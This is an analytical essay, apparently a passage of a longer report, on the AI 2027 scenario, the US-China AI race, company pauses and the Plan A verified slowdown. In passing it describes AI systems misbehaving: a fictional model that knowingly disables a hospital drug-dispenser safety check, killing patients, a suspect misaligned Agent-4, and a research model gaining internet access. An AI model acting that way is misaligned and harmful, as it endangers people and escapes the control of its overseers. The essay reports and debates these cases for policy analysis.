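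To apply this to the committee with invented numbers, suppose its members think that continuing with Agent-4 has a 40% chance of ending well and that a pause would raise this to 80%. Suppose also that they place no value on a Chinese victory, and that America is certain to finish first if it doesn't pause. Pausing is then better as long as it gives China less than a 50% chance of finishing first. If they instead think the chances of ending well are 90% without a pause and 95% with one, pausing is better only if China's chance stays below about 5%.

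A purely selfish committee could thus vote either way with DeepCent in the same position. The vote depends on how dangerous the members think Agent-4 is, and because the evidence is inconclusive, each member can choose the estimate that supports what they already wanted to do.

### Does the haste depend on China?

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld's variant of the story published by the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. China still steals Agent-2, but the American companies hurry mainly because of each other. One rival, NeuroMorph, sells a model that knowingly removes a safety check from a hospital's drug dispensers, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 9%. But OpenBrain is pulling ahead, so NeuroMorph starts using a successor internally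 without being sure that the problem is gone.

The formula for a leader's safety supports the same conclusion. A domestic rival one month behind puts more pressure on the leader than a Chinese rival six months behind, unless the domestic rival cares less than a sixth as much about losing as the Chinese rival does. Real American companies are now about as close together as Veld's.

Yet in Veld's version the White House orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, although it knows that this could lose the race to China. This decision is easier because another company's model, Elara-3, is nearly as good. The government has the two models test each other and lets Elara-3 continue under strict controls. Competition at home makes the companies careless but also gives the government a substitute for the suspect model. Veld also assumed a somewhat more competent government and slightly easier alignment,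 so competition alone doesn't account for the different decision. And because his variant is a story from the same project, it shows only that the plot can produce haste without China and isn't evidence that this would happen.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, reached a similar view of the theft from a more pessimistic starting point. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". But he doubts that China will steal Agent-2 by February 2027. He thinks its leaders are content to follow closely and take algorithmic secrets, and are less keen to use up intelligence operatives on stealing weights. He doesn't think this matters much to the story, because American intelligence might notice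 China nationalising its laboratories, and the US would then react in much the same way.

Harms expects the warnings about misalignment to be real but ambiguous. The models will behave terribly at some times and very cooperatively at others, and managers will treat the problem as they would a difficult employee. With rivals close behind, people in charge will learn to ignore the warnings. This is plausible when the warnings are ambiguous, but it is less useful for predicting what a company would do after an incident that nobody can explain away.

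### Laboratories that did stop

OpenAI had such an incident in September 2026, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenBrain's leaders never do anything like this in the race ending, so the scenario was too pessimistic about whether a leading company would pause at all.

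Still, the September pause lasted 11 days, less than a fifth of OpenBrain's two-month lead. OpenAI could fix the problem by improving its containment and then resume, whereas OpenBrain's safety team wants the company to give up its best model on circumstantial evidence, with no date for an equally good replacement. No laboratory is publicly known to have faced that choice.

The companies' own explanations of why they don't slow down for longer are close to the model. In July Fortune (2026) reported that no laboratory could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted government-backed rules that applied to all of them at once, with a way to verify the slowdown. The long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage comes up as a further obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*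 (2026) reported that in June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for an internationally coordinated way to pause.

OpenAI's leaders also moved toward restraint during the autumn. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

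These proposals call for developers to stop together, and so far nobody has had to give up a lead for them. At present, an American company that slows down has to worry first about its American rivals, which are weeks behind. If the American companies agreed on limits, that reason to hurry would weaken, and a Chinese developer outside the agreement would become the main reason left.

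## How the story is used for and against racing China

People who want the United States to race China and people who want both countries to slow down can both find support in AI 2027, because its plot combines three independent claims. The first is that China can steal the best American model, and the second is that AI that does AI research turns a lead of months into one of years. Those two alone would make the story an argument for better security and more speed. The third is that the most advanced models are hard to align, so a country can win the race and still lose control of what it has built, which makes the story a warning about the race itself.

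### The case for staying ahead

The argument for racing is older than AI 2027. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays urging the US government to lock down the AI labs and reach superintelligence before China. In the chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

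A few months later, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China took up the same reasoning and recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) recounts this in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) (roughly, "'China can't be allowed to catch up', America's AI giants grow more hawkish"). AI 2027 came out the following spring, so neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission could have drawn on it.

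AI 2027 shares many elements with Aschenbrenner's argument, including the vulnerable laboratories. Aschenbrenner also named the danger of self-destruction as one of the open questions. But he wanted America to win, and in the race ending of AI 2027, nearly everyone dies even though America stays ahead of China.

Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of AI 2027 in government. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). He then interviewed Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest and was worried about this sort of thing. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He explained that part of the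 arms race is the question of whether China would pause too. If it didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes that last phrase as a concern about pausing to focus on safety, alongside other officials' arguments for deregulation. Vance was less certain in the full exchange. Douthat had asked about an AI that was already slipping out of control, and Vance said twice that he didn't know what the government could do.

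Vance's answer treats China as a close rival, as AI 2027 does, but leaves out what happens to China in the story. Neither ending has a Chinese-controlled AI ruling Americans, because China doesn't control its own AI. In the race ending, the American President, not China's leader, turns down a pause.

Vance also expected much less job loss than the scenario describes. City Journal quotes him telling Douthat that technology "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers". In AI 2027, companies dismiss whole departments after OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3. The two parts of Vance's view are hard to reconcile, because an AI that mostly helps people do their existing jobs seems unlikely to enslave a country. He may expect technology to follow its historical pattern for a while and then depart from it.

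It is unclear from the interview whether Vance got his worry about China from AI 2027 or already had it. American politicians had talked this way for years, and they still do independently of the scenario. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development on the grounds that whoever wins the AI race wins, according to 观察者网's retelling of a Guardian article. In the same article, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a more moderate position and would accept a slowdown only so far as it gives China no room to catch up.

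Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that this trade-off is mostly imaginary, because the effect of safety on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain." He may well be right about ordinary safety work, but in AI 2027 replacing Agent-4 with a safer model uses up America's entire lead.

### A lead that can be stolen

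Weak security at the laboratories can also be an argument against racing. An early response to Aschenbrenner, *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, supported building more power plants and data centres in America but called it a mistake to advance frontier models faster. It argued that security had to be fixed first, or the United States would hand everything over.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that it makes no sense for America to let its laboratories push the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. The laboratories justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China, but a state could steal a superhuman automated researcher from them, and they would then have no lead left to use for safety work. The evidence includes a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI by Hacktron, a cybersecurity start-up, which took over two employee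 accounts. An attacker who controlled an employee's account would still need to take further steps to copy the weights.

Harjas bases the theft on the same worries as AI 2027 but gives it a larger effect. OpenBrain keeps a two-month lead, but this hardly affects the conclusion because two months is too little time to build a safer model.

Time is a bigger problem for the argument. In AI 2027, OpenBrain takes about twelve months to reach security level 5, even with the government's help. If American companies stopped work for that long and China did not, the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated would be gone before the laboratories were secure. Harjas's proposal therefore works only if the security work takes much less than twelve months, or if China slows down too.

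In a long interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that slowing American AI progress would also slow China's, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The distillation campaigns give his argument some support. But a follower that copies can still close the gap when the leader stops, as DeepCent does in the slowdown ending. His argument is a good reason to doubt that China would race far ahead during an American pause, but a weaker reason to think that America would keep its lead.

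### A plan to stop the race

AI 2027 treats the race as a cause of the disaster. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that people at the companies talk of building superintelligence before China and then "beating China", but rarely say in public what this would involve. AI 2027 was partly meant to show what it would involve. He also said that the companies skip security measures such as separating their research teams because these would slow them down relative to competitors. If so, racing makes the companies' model weights easier to steal, and a theft would then make the race closer.

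In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario with the opposite purpose. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes the scenario's term for the deal, a "verified slowdown", in which each country can check that the other is complying.

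Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They then locate existing chips using sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres. Plan A estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors can inspect and which have monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

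Companies in both countries continue to train models under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. They keep these systems in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. They spend the following years using the systems to work on alignment.

It would be a slowdown only compared with AI 2027. In the scenario, just 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the economy roughly doubles each year.

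Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox four principles behind the plan. The first is to buy time. The second is for developers to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, and the third is to let other companies and countries catch up. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the data centres built under it are to be destroyed, so that a new race wouldn't start with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

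The second principle reduces what there is to steal. Research secrets are harder to protect than weights, so Plan A doesn't try to keep them secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This would make espionage against researchers largely pointless, but it would also help anyone who wants to cheat.

Plan A takes from AI 2027 the idea that the losing side wants a treaty. China, like America, would fear losing control of AI, and because it is behind in the race, an enforced tie would improve its position. Unlike in AI 2027, the United States does not refuse. Alexander acknowledges that the plan's United States makes only good decisions while every other country acts in its own interest. Plan A can therefore show that an agreement might work if a President wanted one, but it gives little reason to expect that a President would.

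### Would a deal happen, and would it last?

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 4–17% that the plan is adopted and avoids catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Under current conditions, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

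Politics is the most obvious obstacle. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress, tension with China and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo replied that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. Two months later, Trump rejected a slowdown. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

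The plan assumes that by 2028 American leaders will believe in a race to superintelligence and connect everything they do about AI with China. A reader who commented on the announcement objected that leaders who believed this would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave something so dangerous in private hands. The objection is strong, because the President in AI 2027's slowdown ending already goes a good way toward doing this.

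A deal could also collapse after both sides sign it. Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. He takes this as a reason to use the time well rather than pause indefinitely. It also counts against Plan S, a much longer shutdown that the authors discuss as an alternative. (Plan D is the opposite, in which everyone races on.) Some readers would go further than Plan A and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. In the online discussion, a defender of Plan A granted that this might be as good or better, but worried that a hidden project would then matter more, because nobody else would be moving ahead.

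Cheating is a danger under Plan A too. Plan A calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its chips, it would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Another reader found this baffling, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive and the cheaters could read everyone else's research. The small number of chips partly explains the estimate. If only compute mattered, 1.5% of China's chips would take 67 years to do what all of them do in one. But published algorithms would shorten that. The safety margin, one of the most important and least certain numbers in the plan, depends on how useful those algorithms are to someone with few chips.

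Kokotajlo imagines the two countries cooperating continuously, rather than signing a single treaty and leaving it alone. He compares this to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. On this view, a Chinese theft of weights wouldn't have to rule out cooperation, but it would give American opponents of a deal their best argument.

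### Does the story feed the race?

SE Gyges, a pseudonymous critic of AI 2027, argued in an online exchange that the intentions behind it don't matter much, because readers broadly take it as a cautionary tale about competition with China. Gyges's main example of such a reader was Vance. Gyges wrote that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it appeared to have failed completely. Gyges blamed the thriller plot for drowning out the safety argument. Gyges also blamed the endings, in which Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI is ever aligned, so that safety and American victory conveniently require the same thing.

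One politician's answer is weak evidence of how readers in general took the story. Another participant saw the same answer as a success because, after a decade in which Washington's default was that America must beat China, a vice president had not dismissed a pause out of hand. In a video, 80,000 Hours retold the theft and the two-month gap in detail, then told viewers that this was about how competition works when the stakes are so high, not about any one country being evil.

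Gyges has a better case about the endings. A fair defense of AI 2027 is that DeepCent fails at alignment because it is behind, not because it is Chinese, and that a Chinese company in front might have done what OpenBrain did. But the lesson that only the leader can slow down for safety is also a reason to make sure you are the leader, and a reader in Washington could easily take it that way.

Many people have also benefited from the idea of a race without relying on AI 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces how companies used the idea to seek defence contracts and lighter regulation. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started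 a hedge fund after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

The race has even justified opposite policies on the same product. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by selling them. An argument isn't wrong because someone profits from it, and Transformer grants that some of the people making this one are sincere. Still, when "beating China" can support either side of a dispute over chips, the phrase isn't doing much of the work. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder also funded RAND and another research centre that, by its account, helped to shape the export controls.)

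Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of an AI race. They argue that a race has a finish line, whereas AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader often speeds up its competitors. In their view, the only lasting way to win would be to conquer or permanently disable the other side. AI 2027 is largely consistent with that view, since its American victory ends with the Chinese government gone. The disagreement is over whether AI can speed up its own development enough to make a lead grow. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a durable advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 25, and a reader who accepts that number has little reason to find the lack of a finish line reassuring.

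Their other criticism is that talk of a race can create one. Each country invests to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and both then have evidence that the race is real. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher quoted by Transformer, also calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. One anecdote supports this. After the Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the declaration had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Guancha presents the American fear of China as an absurd story spreading among executives who worry less about human extinction.

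AI 2027 anticipates the charge in a footnote, which denies any attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and says "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". This answers an accusation about motives, but the critics are mostly worried about effects. Kokotajlo gave a better reply to 80,000 Hours, saying that the companies were already trying to beat China to superintelligence, that many of their researchers expected events like those in the story, and that outsiders needed to know. Withholding the story would not have stopped the companies. It might have spared governments one more vivid picture of losing to China, but they already had plenty of those. Until Plan A, Kokotajlo and his coauthors had given governments no alternative to aim for that was nearly as detailed.
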